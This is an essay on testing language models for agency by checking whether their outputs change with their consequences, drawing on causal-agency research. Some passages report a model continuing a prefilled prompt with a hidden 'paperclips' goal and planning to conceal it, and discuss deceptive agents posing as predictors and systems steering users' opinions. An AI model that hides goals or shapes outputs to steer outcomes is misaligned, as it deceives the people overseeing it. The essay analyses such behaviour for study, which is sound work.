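# Consequence sensitivity as a causal test of agency in language models

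## Predicting text and acting for a result

Consequence sensitivity is a change in a system's outputs caused by a change in what those outputs would bring about. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses it to define agency. An agent, roughly, is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm is an agent by this definition because it will probably change its prices if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it will not adjust itself when the pipe gets wider.

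Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a hard case for this idea. They are first trained to predict what text comes next, and people wrote much of their training text to get something, such as a sale or an apology. A model that imitates such writing well will look as if it is trying to get something too, whether or not it is.

### From a prompt to the next word

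Suppose an investment fund gives a language model some recent news about a company, followed by the opening of an analyst's note: "Over the next twelve months the share price will". The fund intends to trade on whatever comes next. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

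p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If "fall", "rise" and "stagnate" scored 2, 1 and 0, and every other token scored far lower, the three words would get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A sampling program draws one token with these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A forecast of several paragraphs takes several hundred rounds.

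The scores depend on the model's weights, millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and pretraining is the first and largest phase of setting them. It takes a huge collection of existing documents and adjusts the weights to make the following sum as small as possible over all of them:

loss = −Σ log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the token that came next. In the ideal case described in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), a model flexible enough to represent any function would give each token a probability equal to the frequency with which it followed the same preceding text in the training data. If a thousand notes in the collection opened with the fund's exact prompt and 670 of them continued with "fall", the ideal probability of "fall" would be 0.67. Almost no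 long prompt occurs even once in the training data, so a real model has to generalise. It does so better the more its weights capture about companies, markets and the habits of analysts.

That figure of 0.67 measures what analysts write, not the chance that the share price falls. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* makes the general point that a language model's probabilities measure which tokens are likely to complete an input, rather than whether the completed claim is true.

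*Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) explains that during pretraining, the model makes each guess from the words of the original document, never from words it has generated itself. A wrong guess increases the loss but doesn't change what comes next in the document. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous researcher janus argued that this training gives the model no direct incentive to control its prompts, because the model never influences them during training.

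Later training on rewards works differently. The developer has the model write whole responses, scores each one, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. At this stage researchers usually describe the model as a policy, meaning a rule, possibly random, that maps what a system observes to what it outputs. In the version that *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) sets out, the training raises the expected reward while holding the policy close to a reference model, typically the one it started from. One common way to write this is

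maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D(π, π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward, D a measure of how far the policy π has drifted from the reference π_ref, and β the price of drifting. Often the reward stands in for human opinion. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions serve as the scores. Should those people happen to like confident forecasts, the fund's model will drift towards confidence, whatever share prices do.

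Pretraining scores a guess against a fixed text, while reward training scores a response by how evaluators react to it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a predictor whose training ignores the effects of its answers. They object that training on human feedback rewards outputs for their effects on the evaluators. LawZero goes further and equates training a model to please with training it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs, in the minimal sense that those consequences influence the outputs. That doesn't seem to follow, because raters' approval may only teach the model a habit of confident prose, which it would produce even for a reader who was going to ignore it. Reward training is a good reason to look for consequence sensitivity in a model, but it doesn't show that the model has any.

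### Two readings of one forecast

Suppose the model completes the fund's note with "fall sharply, and holders should sell now". The fund sells, other investors follow, and the price drops. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a nearly identical case, in which a model whose forecasts guide trades might predict a decline and cause it by setting off a sell-off.

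The completion can be read as an estimate or as an action. If it is an estimate, the model is a predictor, a system whose outputs estimate what text or event will occur and which has no preference about outcomes. Here it has estimated what the depicted author would write. The depicted author is the writer or character whose text the model is continuing, in this case a gloomy analyst. If the completion is an action, the model produced "fall" because of what that word would lead the fund to do.

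Goals appear on the prediction reading as well as the action reading. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a pretrained model the start of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model continues with David writing a lukewarm reference that spoils her chances. To write this, it has to track what David wants, what he thinks Linda knows, and what sort of story the implied author is telling. All the strategy in the completion can be attributed to David rather than to the model.

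Now let the fund's prompt contain a hint that the analyst has bet against the company and profits if the price drops. A competent predictor will continue with the sort of note such a person writes, alarming and selective, with a push to sell quickly. A system that itself wanted the price to drop could write the identical note. Bayes' rule shows how little the note then settles:

odds(scheme : prediction, after reading) = [ P(note | scheme) / P(note | prediction) ] × odds before reading

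When the predictor depicts schemers well, the fraction in brackets is close to one and the reader's odds barely change. Greater skill makes this problem worse, because a reader could identify a less skilled predictor by its mistakes in depicting schemers.

Seeing more of the transcript doesn't help much either, even when it includes passages that read like private thoughts. Marks and colleagues asked the model Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and started its reasoning for it with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", planned how to keep the goal hidden, and then gave the user a bland and friendly answer. The AI that turns everything into paperclips is a stock figure in writing about AI takeover, and the three researchers find it extremely implausible that any part of the model's training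 would have rewarded that goal. They conclude that the model was probably filling in a plausible secret for an AI character rather than confessing to a real one. Their conclusion is convincing, but it depends on outside knowledge about paperclips and about how the company trained the model. If the model had named a less famous goal, the same transcript would have been much harder to dismiss.

Hubinger and colleagues encountered the problem when they listed questions meant to reveal agency, such as what a model would do if humans wanted to shut it down. They note that a predictor set up to continue an agent's text will give an agent's answers. Their partial remedy is to ask people the same questions. A model that appears much more agentic than humans is probably not just predicting a human. As they concede, it could still be predicting something more agentic than a human. A deceptive model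 could also give whatever answers helped it avoid detection.

### What rides on the difference

The fund needs different precautions depending on which reading is right. If the model is a predictor, the fund should worry about whose words it is predicting, and can change that by rewriting the prompt. Rewriting the prompt won't solve the problem if the model picks its words for their effect on the fund's trades, because it will pick its answer to the new prompt in the same way.

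*Simulators* raised the larger version of this question in 2022. In it, janus proposed separating the model, as a simulator, from the characters it produces, and compared the model to a law of physics, which governs goal-directed creatures and rocks alike. On this account, a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective, and in a clear sense the network doesn't want what its characters want, because it would simulate a character with the opposite goals just as readily. If an enthusiastic broker replaces the fund's gloomy analyst, the same weights produce a glowing note.

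Hubinger and colleagues built a safety strategy on a similar picture a few months later. They proposed giving a powerful model a context in which the most likely continuation is excellent work by human researchers, and then using that work. They said a language model might be a predictive model of the world, but the alternatives they listed included a loose collection of heuristics, an agent that minimises its own prediction error, and a deceptive agent trying to gain power. The strategy requires the model to be a predictor, and in particular not a deceptive agent posing as one. They thought pretraining was relatively unlikely to produce such an agent, but they were much less sure about models later trained on human feedback.

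Later discussion has questioned the premise in two ways. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* replies to janus that prediction alone can create a feedback loop with the world. For example, a chatbot finds a good way to explain a formula, and its users repeat the explanation in papers and blogs. Those pages enter the next training collection, and the next round of training reinforces whatever computation produced the explanation. Janus's point still holds for a single training run on a fixed collection, but it looks weaker over several generations of models.

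The other challenge comes from later training. Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining yields a model that can simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. They leave open whether all the agency belongs to this character or whether the underlying model has some of its own. In one relevant experiment, they wrote a user's message that promised one task if a coin came up heads and another if it came up tails, cut it off at "it came up", and let the model continue. In one version, heads meant a harmless sum about dice and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, which paired five tasks the model favours with five it disfavours and swapped the sides of the coin, it gave substantially more probability to the side that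 led to the favoured task. The pretrained model typically stayed near 50%.

A pure predictor of coin tosses should not do that. But the result doesn't show that the model itself has a preference. The model may have adopted the Assistant's preferences as its own, it may have learned to predict stories in which events go the Assistant's way, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. The researchers mention all three explanations and regard the result as evidence only against the extreme view that a model is still nothing but a predictor after later training.

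### Changing what the output would cause

The coin experiment provides more evidence than a single transcript because it compares cases that differ in what an output leads to. We can make that idea exact with a causal graph, a diagram with a dot for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. For the fund, arrows run from the news to the forecast, from the forecast to the fund's trades, and from the trades to the price. Another arrow runs directly from the news to the price, since bad news lowers a share's price whether or not anyone writes a forecast.

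An intervention sets a variable in the graph to some value, or changes the rule by which the variable responds to its causes, and lets everything else run as before. Someone who only observes a market may notice that prices tend to fall after gloomy forecasts, but bad news could be causing both. Forcing the forecast to be "fall" on randomly chosen days, whatever the news, makes it possible to find out what the forecast itself does. A counterfactual question is about one particular case, such as whether a price that dropped after a forecast of "fall" would still have dropped that same day, with the same news and the same luck, had the forecast been "rise".

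The test for agency changes the arrow from forecast to trades, which comes after the forecast, and then checks whether the forecast changes. Normally, a change later in the chain cannot affect what comes earlier. If the forecast does change, information about the new arrangement must have reached the system before it answered, and the answer must depend on that information. The everyday definition of an agent is looser. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls something an agent if it acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt its policy. That definition does not help with a single forecast that never gets feedback. The causal test instead depends on whether the output would change if its consequences were different and everything else stayed the same.

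The fund could run the same prompt under two arrangements and let the model know which one holds. Under one, a trading program sells as soon as the forecast is "fall". Under the other, the forecast goes into a sealed file that nobody opens until the year is over. The quantity of interest is the difference

p("fall" | program sells) − p("fall" | sealed file)

and a model that gives 0.67 both times shows no sensitivity to this consequence. Hubinger and colleagues suggested a comparison of the same kind in 2023. Tell the model that people will try to do whatever it says, ask which experiment they will run next and how it will turn out, and check whether the answers lean towards simple experiments. Then ask again, this time telling the model that people will ignore what it says.

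A difference would be harder to interpret than a zero, because it is difficult to keep everything else the same. The fund's selling pushes the price down, so an accurate forecaster should predict a lower price when the program is switched on, even with no stake in the outcome. The model also learns about the arrangement by reading about it. Analysts write differently when they know a fund will trade on their words, so a model that only estimates what analysts write should also shift its probabilities.

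## The causal definition of an agent

Kenton and colleagues use the rock in the pipe as an example because it happens to be a perfect plug. Nobody could tell from the results alone that an engineer hadn't cut it to size. Unlike the rock, the firm has a reason for what it does. It sets its prices as it does because it expects them to bring in profit. The idea that reasons move an agent's outputs comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a series of experiments and prove that, under certain assumptions, the experiments identify every agent in a system and each agent's goal.

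### Variables and their mechanisms

The definition starts from a structural causal model, in which every variable is a function of its direct causes and some random noise:

V = f(causes of V, noise)

In the fund's case, the share price is a function of the news, the fund's trades and luck. An ordinary causal model treats such functions as fixed, while a mechanised causal model represents them as variables too. Each ordinary variable, called an object-level variable, is paired with a mechanism variable, which determines how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The fund's trades are an object-level variable, and the program that turns forecasts into trades is their mechanism. When an agent chooses the value of an object-level variable, the mechanism is the agent's policy.

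The construction comes from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), which Kenton and colleagues drew on before its publication. Hammond and colleagues label in advance which variables are decisions and which are payoffs. Kenton and colleagues remove these labels because they want to discover which variables are which.

Researchers who study causes usually assume that mechanisms are independent, so that altering one does not change the others. Countries differ in how much high ground they have, but the physical law that makes air colder at altitude is the same in all of them. Policies break this assumption. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm then decides whether to hire, seeing only the worker's education. The firm gains 3 if it hires a hard worker, loses 2 if it hires a lazy one, and loses 1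 if it turns a hard worker away. If education reveals nothing about the worker's character, hiring is the better policy when more than a third of workers are hard-working, so the firm's policy should depend on that share.

If the share of hard workers falls from a half to a fifth, the firm's response depends on timing. If the firm knows about the fall when it sets its policy, it stops hiring and loses 0.2 per applicant on average. If the firm has already committed to a policy when the share falls, it keeps hiring and loses 1.0. Hammond and colleagues call the early change a pre-policy intervention and the late one a post-policy intervention. Only the early change can show whether the firm adapts. In a mechanised model, the early change is a mechanism intervention, which changes how a variable depends on its causes and allows the system to learn of the change and adapt.

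### The mouse and the cheese

The smallest example in *Discovering Agents* has a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). Because of some ice, its final position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Going right can succeed in two ways, so

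P(cheese | right) = p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left succeeds with probability 0.30. Now an experimenter moves the cheese, so that q = 0.1, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. Going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, and a mouse that adapts will turn left. It should also turn left if the cheese stays put and the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side.

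| Ice (p) | Cheese (q) | Success going right | Success going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

In general, going right beats going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The last row of the table is a control, because a mouse that turned round whenever something in the box had changed would pass in the two middle rows and fail in the last one.

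A clockwork mouse that always turns right does as well as a real one when p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, and nobody could tell it from a real one by watching it at those settings, however long they watched. The difference appears only in the arrows between mechanisms. The real mouse's policy has arrows running to it from the mechanism of X (the ice) and the mechanism of U (the placing of the cheese), which the clockwork mouse's policy lacks.

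The mouse learns about a change through repeated trials, so a mechanism intervention has to last through all of them. An intervention on an object-level variable, such as pushing the mouse to the left, happens in a single trial after the mouse's behaviour has settled, so it has no chance to adapt.

### Separating aims from means

The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but it has no interest in the ice itself. To separate an aim from a means, the experimenter cuts links between variables and lets the mouse learn of the change. Suppose a lottery now decides whether the mouse gets cheese, so that its position makes no difference. A mouse that was after cheese will stop adjusting to the ice. Its response to the rule for handing out cheese can't be removed in the same way, because in this model getting the cheese affects no other variable, so there is no further link to cut.

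Some responses serve no aim. Imagine a nervous mouse that bolts left whenever it hears somebody moving the cheese. Its policy depends on where the cheese goes, but it would still bolt left if both exits led to the same square and its choice made no difference. A mouse that was after the cheese would have no reason to change its choice in that case.

Kenton and colleagues combine the two checks into the definition of a terminal edge, which is an arrow from the mechanism of one variable, W, to the mechanism of another, V, such that:

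- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when the variables that W directly affects no longer depend on W; and
- V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism when the variables that V directly affects no longer depend on V.

If both conditions hold, V is a decision and W is something the decision is for. The arrow from the placing of the cheese to the mouse's policy is terminal, but the arrow from the ice to the policy isn't, because it disappears in the lottery.

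The sealed file in the fund's comparison is a control condition in which the outcome no longer depends on the language model's output. If the forecast still changes with the trading program's rules when the program will never receive it, the model isn't adjusting the forecast to influence the price. Something else about the rules, or about how they are described, is changing the forecast.

### Finding agents by experiment

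The procedure has two stages. In the first, Algorithm 1 finds the arrows. The experimenter picks two variables, holds all the others fixed by intervention, sets one of the pair to different values and checks whether the other changes. If it changes under any setting of the remaining variables, the experimenter draws an arrow. The mouse's box has three object-level variables and three mechanisms, which gives thirty ordered pairs to check, each under many settings of the other four variables. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that quicker methods exist. Measuring a policy is also slow, because the mouse has to learn until its behaviour settles and then make many more runs; an exact measurement would take infinitely many. In the second stage, the experimenter applies the two link-cutting checks to each arrow between mechanisms and marks the terminal ones.

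Algorithm 2 needs no further experiments. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, this gives one agent, which decides D for the sake of U, with X as a chance variable in between. The algorithm identifies no agents in a causal chain where no mechanism responds to any other.

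Theorem 1 proves that the two algorithms together recover the correct diagram. It rests on five assumptions, of which best response is by far the most demanding. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent must choose the policy with the highest expected utility in the changed world, in every situation it could face. That requires awareness, since an agent that hadn't learned of a change couldn't respond to it optimally. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) includes awareness in its definition, under which agents would adapt if they "were aware that their decisions influenced the world in a different way". The definition also requires the adaptation to maintain or improve performance towards an objective, which would exclude the nervous mouse for another reason.

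The remaining assumptions are more technical. Agents break ties consistently, so they never switch policy without a motive. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's. Only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming terminal edges.

The proof is easiest to follow for a single decision. The experimenter sets the path from the decision to the utility so that the agent gets 1 for choosing 1 and 0 otherwise. A best-responding agent chooses 1. When the experimenter reverses the rule for the utility, the agent's choice flips, so the experimenter adds an arrow to the diagram. The experimenter then cuts off the decision's effects. Every policy now does equally well, so an agent that breaks ties consistently keeps the same choice, and the arrow counts as terminal.

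This reasoning shows that the experiments will find any ideal agents a system contains, but not that whatever passes the experiments is an ideal agent. The assumption that only decisions receive terminal edges rules out false positives by stipulation. Kenton and colleagues also list weaker conditions under which Algorithm 2 will find a decision, though it may then find false ones as well. The model has to include the utility, or a variable on the causal path to it, and that variable has to matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter needs interventions that change which policy is best, and the agent has to be able to respond to them. A real mouse, which learns slowly and makes mistakes, can meet these conditions but not the stricter condition of best response. A negative result is therefore ambiguous, because the mouse may not care about cheese or may not have noticed that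 the cheese moved.

Hammond and colleagues allow for imperfect agents. Their framework includes a rule, which they call a rationality relation, for how each agent picks its policy, and this rule can let an agent choose any policy within a small margin of the best. Theorem 1 doesn't extend to such agents.

The algorithms fail in two cases even when the agents are ideal. If a robot helping a human shares the human's utility, the terminal edges join all their decisions and Algorithm 2 reports one agent. The algorithm can also miss an agent when one player's choice directly affects only the other player's payoff, and affects the first player's payoff only because the other player adjusts its policy in response. It then classes the first player's choice and payoff as chance. Kenton and colleagues think the graph of mechanisms is right in both cases and that the error arises when the graph is translated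 into agents.

### How the verdict depends on the variables

The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which a workshop then builds and which gives a correct or incorrect reading. When the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the reading, the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is its utility, because the designer would have drawn a different blueprint if the required temperature scale had been different. Without the blueprint in the model, the thermometer itself adapts to the scale, so the modeller will class it as the decision. If the modeller leaves out the reading instead, the designer's aim will be to produce a particular kind of thermometer.

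Kenton and colleagues accept this and compare a choice of variables to a frame of reference. That seems reasonable, because the three modellers don't contradict one another, and each has found a purpose that the others would recognise. The choice can still determine the answer to the question one cares about. For example, whether a thermostat or a frozen model counts as an agent depends on whether the process that made it is included in the system.

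A wrong diagram can mislead us about a system's incentives. In an actor-critic learning system, for example, the critic predicts how much reward each possible action will bring, and the actor takes the action that the critic rates highest. One plausible diagram treats the critic as the only agent, with accurate predictions as its utility. Standard methods for reading incentives off such diagrams then falsely imply that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings or its reward. The algorithms find two agents, an actor that pursues high ratings and a critic that pursues accuracy. In a coarser model with only the action, the surroundings and the reward, they find a single agent that pursues reward.

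Mechanisms can also reveal an aim that an ordinary diagram does not show. Recommendation systems may push people towards extreme opinions, because extreme opinions make clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. But engineers usually fit such a model to past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the click data would change, which would change the model and then the system's policy. So the policy does respond to how recommendations alter people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that the system could be influencing users in a goal-directed way, and conclude that the original diagram was too ambiguous to support a claim of safety.

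The definition relies on a clean division between object-level variables and mechanisms. Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, commented on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues that the definition works well where the variables divide neatly. A language model's prompt doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is both an object-level input and where the model learns about the mechanisms.

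### Adaptation or a good description

In Dennett's own account of agency, which doesn't require an experiment, taking the intentional stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The alternative is the physical stance, which means predicting its behaviour from the laws of physics and its physical make-up. People find the intentional stance useful for animals and the physical stance useful for planets.

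Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues more or less competently. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [ P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device) ]

A falling stone is a device. Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola, and saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't. There is a strong case for treating the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an agent instead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

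Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's possible goals were the balloons, and a device could react only to its last move and the cell in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. They still favoured an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device. A triangle that followed the walls was also classified as a device, although an observer might say that it wanted to avoid them. For 100 random moves, which neither description fits well, the probability of a device was 0.92.

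Kenton and colleagues give two reasons for preferring their own definition. They treat the earlier method as a compression test, in which a system is an agent if stating its goal shortens the description of its behaviour. This test doesn't work for a system with only a few possible behaviours, because the description is already as short as it can be. The mouse's choice, for example, takes a single bit to state, and mentioning cheese can't shorten that. They also object that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may class an accidentally optimal system, such as the rock, as an agent.

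The point about small choices is hard to dispute. The rock is a weaker example, because Orseau and colleagues always weigh the agent description against a device description, and "it stays where it is" is about as short as a device description can be. A better example would be a toy that the wind happened to blow along the shortest path through a maze. Bayes' rule would wrongly favour an agent, but an experimenter who moved the exit and repeated the run would soon find the mistake. An advantage of the Bayesian method is that it can be applied to a record of past behaviour when nobody can run an experiment. It has trouble with text, however, because a predictor and a schemer could both have written the same words, as with the alarming analyst's note.

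### What adapting to many changes requires

A system can adapt to one change without knowing much. A mouse that always runs towards the smell of cheese will follow the cheese when it moves, and needs no idea of how ice works. Coping with every change is much harder. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that a system which adapts well to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Adapting well means keeping regret low, where

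regret = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the system's policy

The system knows which change has occurred but can't retrain in the new conditions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so to keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

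The proof works by recovering the model from the policy. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) contains a small example of the method. Suppose a system guesses whether a hidden variable is 0 or 1 and scores a point if it is right. In some condition the variable is 0 with a probability P that the experimenter doesn't know, and there the system guesses 0. The experimenter now announces a mixture. With probability m the condition holds as before, and otherwise somebody forces the variable to 1. As m falls, guessing 0 becomes less attractive, and at m = 5/7 the system switches to guessing 1. At the switching point the two guesses must be equally good, so

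P × 5/7 = 1/2, and therefore P = 0.7

The experimenter has learned a fact about the environment just by watching when the system changes its decision. Richens and Everitt repeat this kind of step until they have recovered every variable that affects the utility and the causal links among those variables. The recovered model is exact if the system is optimal. If the system has small regret, the model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links.

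The result holds only under strong conditions. The system must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and with every random mixture of those changes. The best policy must depend on what the environment is like, since otherwise one fixed policy would be enough. The theorem also covers only "almost all" environments, which excludes finely balanced ones, such as an environment in which some variable alters the spread of the outcomes but never their average.

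Finally, Richens and Everitt assume an unmediated task, in which the decision affects the utility directly rather than by changing the environment. The mouse's task fails this condition because its choice matters only through its position. The fund's case also fails it if the forecast works by moving the price. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to tasks where actions do change the environment, for systems whose policies are optimal after every distribution shift.

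Adapting to new goals is different from adapting to new mechanisms. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to recover the true dynamics of an environment from the policy of a system that can pursue many goals in it. Such a system doesn't need to know the causal relations among variables at a single moment. The paper contrasts this result with older theorems by Leonard Savage and others, which show that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. These beliefs fit the behaviour, but the theorems don't show whether they match the world.

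However, having a causal model doesn't distinguish an agent from a predictor. Richens and Everitt assume that the utility function is known, so their method recovers what a system has learned about the world, not its goals. Their standard examples of unmediated tasks are prediction tasks, with accuracy as the utility. A forecaster that stayed accurate through all these changes would need a causal model of the market even if it had no preference about where the share price went.

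## Which part of a language model system adapts

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room gets cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similar reasoning applies to a policy learned through reinforcement learning, which is training on rewards. Once training ends and the weights are frozen, the policy won't change when its actions start to have different effects. If engineers repeat the training in the changed environment, they will get a different policy, so the training process is an agent, though the policy it produces generally isn't.

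In the discussion under the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, one reader objected to this way of counting because most people take agents to be physical systems, and a system plus the history of its making is an odd sort of object. Another reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. A co-author replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat reflects one by its designers. The co-author contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which adapt by themselves instead of inheriting their agency from whatever made them. Humans qualify because they can adjust to a new environment without evolving again.

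### Five places to draw the boundary

In the case of the investment fund and its forecasting model, there are at least five systems that might be doing the adapting.

| System | Action | Outcome | Policy | How it could learn of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | probabilities for the next token | the loss | the current weights | corrections computed from the documents |
| Reward-training run | a whole response | the reward | the current weights | rewards for earlier responses |
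| Frozen model reading a prompt | a forecast | the fund's trades and the price | the rule that turns news into forecasts | the prompt |
| Depicted author | the analyst's note | what the note brings the analyst | the analyst's way of writing | whatever the text implies the analyst knows |
| Model inside software with tools | a tool call, such as a sell order | the completed trade and the price | the model's rule and the software's rules combined | results of earlier calls, returned as text |

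During pretraining, every token in a document produces a correction. The correction pushes the score of each token i in proportion to

(1 if token i came next, otherwise 0) − p(token i)

If the model gives the earlier probabilities of 0.67 for "fall", 0.24 for "rise" and 0.09 for "stagnate", and the document continues with "rise", the correction pushes "rise" up by 0.76 and pushes "fall" and "stagnate" down by 0.67 and 0.09. If an engineer reversed the sign of the loss, training would produce a model that gave the actual next words as little probability as possible. If the loss no longer depended on the model's predictions, every correction would be zero and the documents would have no effect on the weights. The pretraining run therefore passes the causal test, with a low loss as its aim.

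The model doesn't pass the test when the share price is treated as its aim, because the training formula has no term for what the price did after someone published a forecast, and the model's guesses don't change the training documents. Richens and Everitt therefore classify generative AI tasks as unmediated when the model's output isn't included in the training set.

In the simplest kind of reward training, leaving out the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the correction becomes

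r × [ (1 if the model chose token i, otherwise 0) − p(token i) ]

The token is now one that the model produced, and the reward r multiplies everything else. Consequences can affect the run only through r. If r comes from raters who like confident forecasts and they come to prefer hedged ones, a new run will produce a model that hedges. If the fund instead set r to its profit from trading on each forecast, r would depend on how the trades moved the price. If the fund then switched to a program that bought when the forecast was "fall", the next run would probably produce a different model.

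Once the model is frozen, it receives no corrections, and information about a new trading program can reach it only through the prompt. Adaptation would then be a change in the probability the model assigns to "fall" when the prompt describes a different program.

The depicted author is a stranger candidate, but *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, lists "LLM simulacra", the characters that a language model produces, as agents alongside bacteria and governments. A depicted analyst who has bet against the company will write a cheerful note if the bet is changed to pay out on a rise. The analyst's winnings and knowledge exist only in the story. If the prompt opens with a memo that the analyst has never seen, describing the trading program, a well-drawn analyst will write the same note with or without the memo, although the model has read it. The model and the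 author can therefore differ in principle, even if an experimenter would find it hard to separate them.

The last candidate is the model together with the software that runs it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a predictive core attached to an engineered runtime. The runtime composes a prompt, the model replies with text, and the runtime reads the reply as an instruction, carries it out and adds the result to the next prompt. The fund's model might sell a block of shares, read that the price dropped 3% before the order was complete, and sell the rest in smaller blocks, without anyone having described the market to it in advance. But the runtime also holds permissions, spending limits and rules for retrying or stopping, and the model can take account of these only if the runtime writes them into the prompt.

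Some apparent adaptation may happen only in the runtime. Suppose a rule there halves any order the exchange rejects and sends it again. The system as a whole responds to rejections, although the model's output stays the same. Like a thermostat, the rule has a fixed response. If the exchange began to reject orders for being too small, the rule would keep halving them. A model that read the exchange's message could request a larger order, but it is less certain that it would. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that training on records of human activity can leave a model fluent about policies but poor at estimating what its own actions will achieve, and that without feedback from real consequences its behaviour may not update appropriately.

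### Learning of a change by reading

Most frozen policies can respond to a change only if it appears in their usual input. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses two policies for CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When experimenters moved the coin, this policy ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The other was trained on levels with coins in many places, and it went to the coin wherever it was. It needed no retraining because the screen shows where the coin is and it had learned from many coin positions. If coins began to reduce the score, neither policy could detect the change, because the screen wouldn't show it.

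In explaining why their method reliably classifies humans as agents, Kenton and colleagues mention that an experimenter can tell a human about a changed consequence in ordinary language. An experimenter can also do this with a language model, because a prompt can describe almost any change that people can put into words, including changes that no developer had in mind during training. MacDermott and colleagues borrow a scale from Dennett, who distinguishes creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning, and by learning from others. They place language models on the last and highest level, partly because a prompt can teach them things. They also point out that adaptation happens at different speeds. A species may grow warmer fur over many generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. Prompting a language model is a fast adaptation like putting on a coat, whereas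 retraining it is a slower one.

Richens and Everitt divide adaptation in a similar way, into retraining in the new conditions and generalising from what the system already knows. They represent a system's behaviour across many changes as a policy oracle, which is a map from changed worlds to policies:

Π : σ ↦ π_σ(decision | observations)

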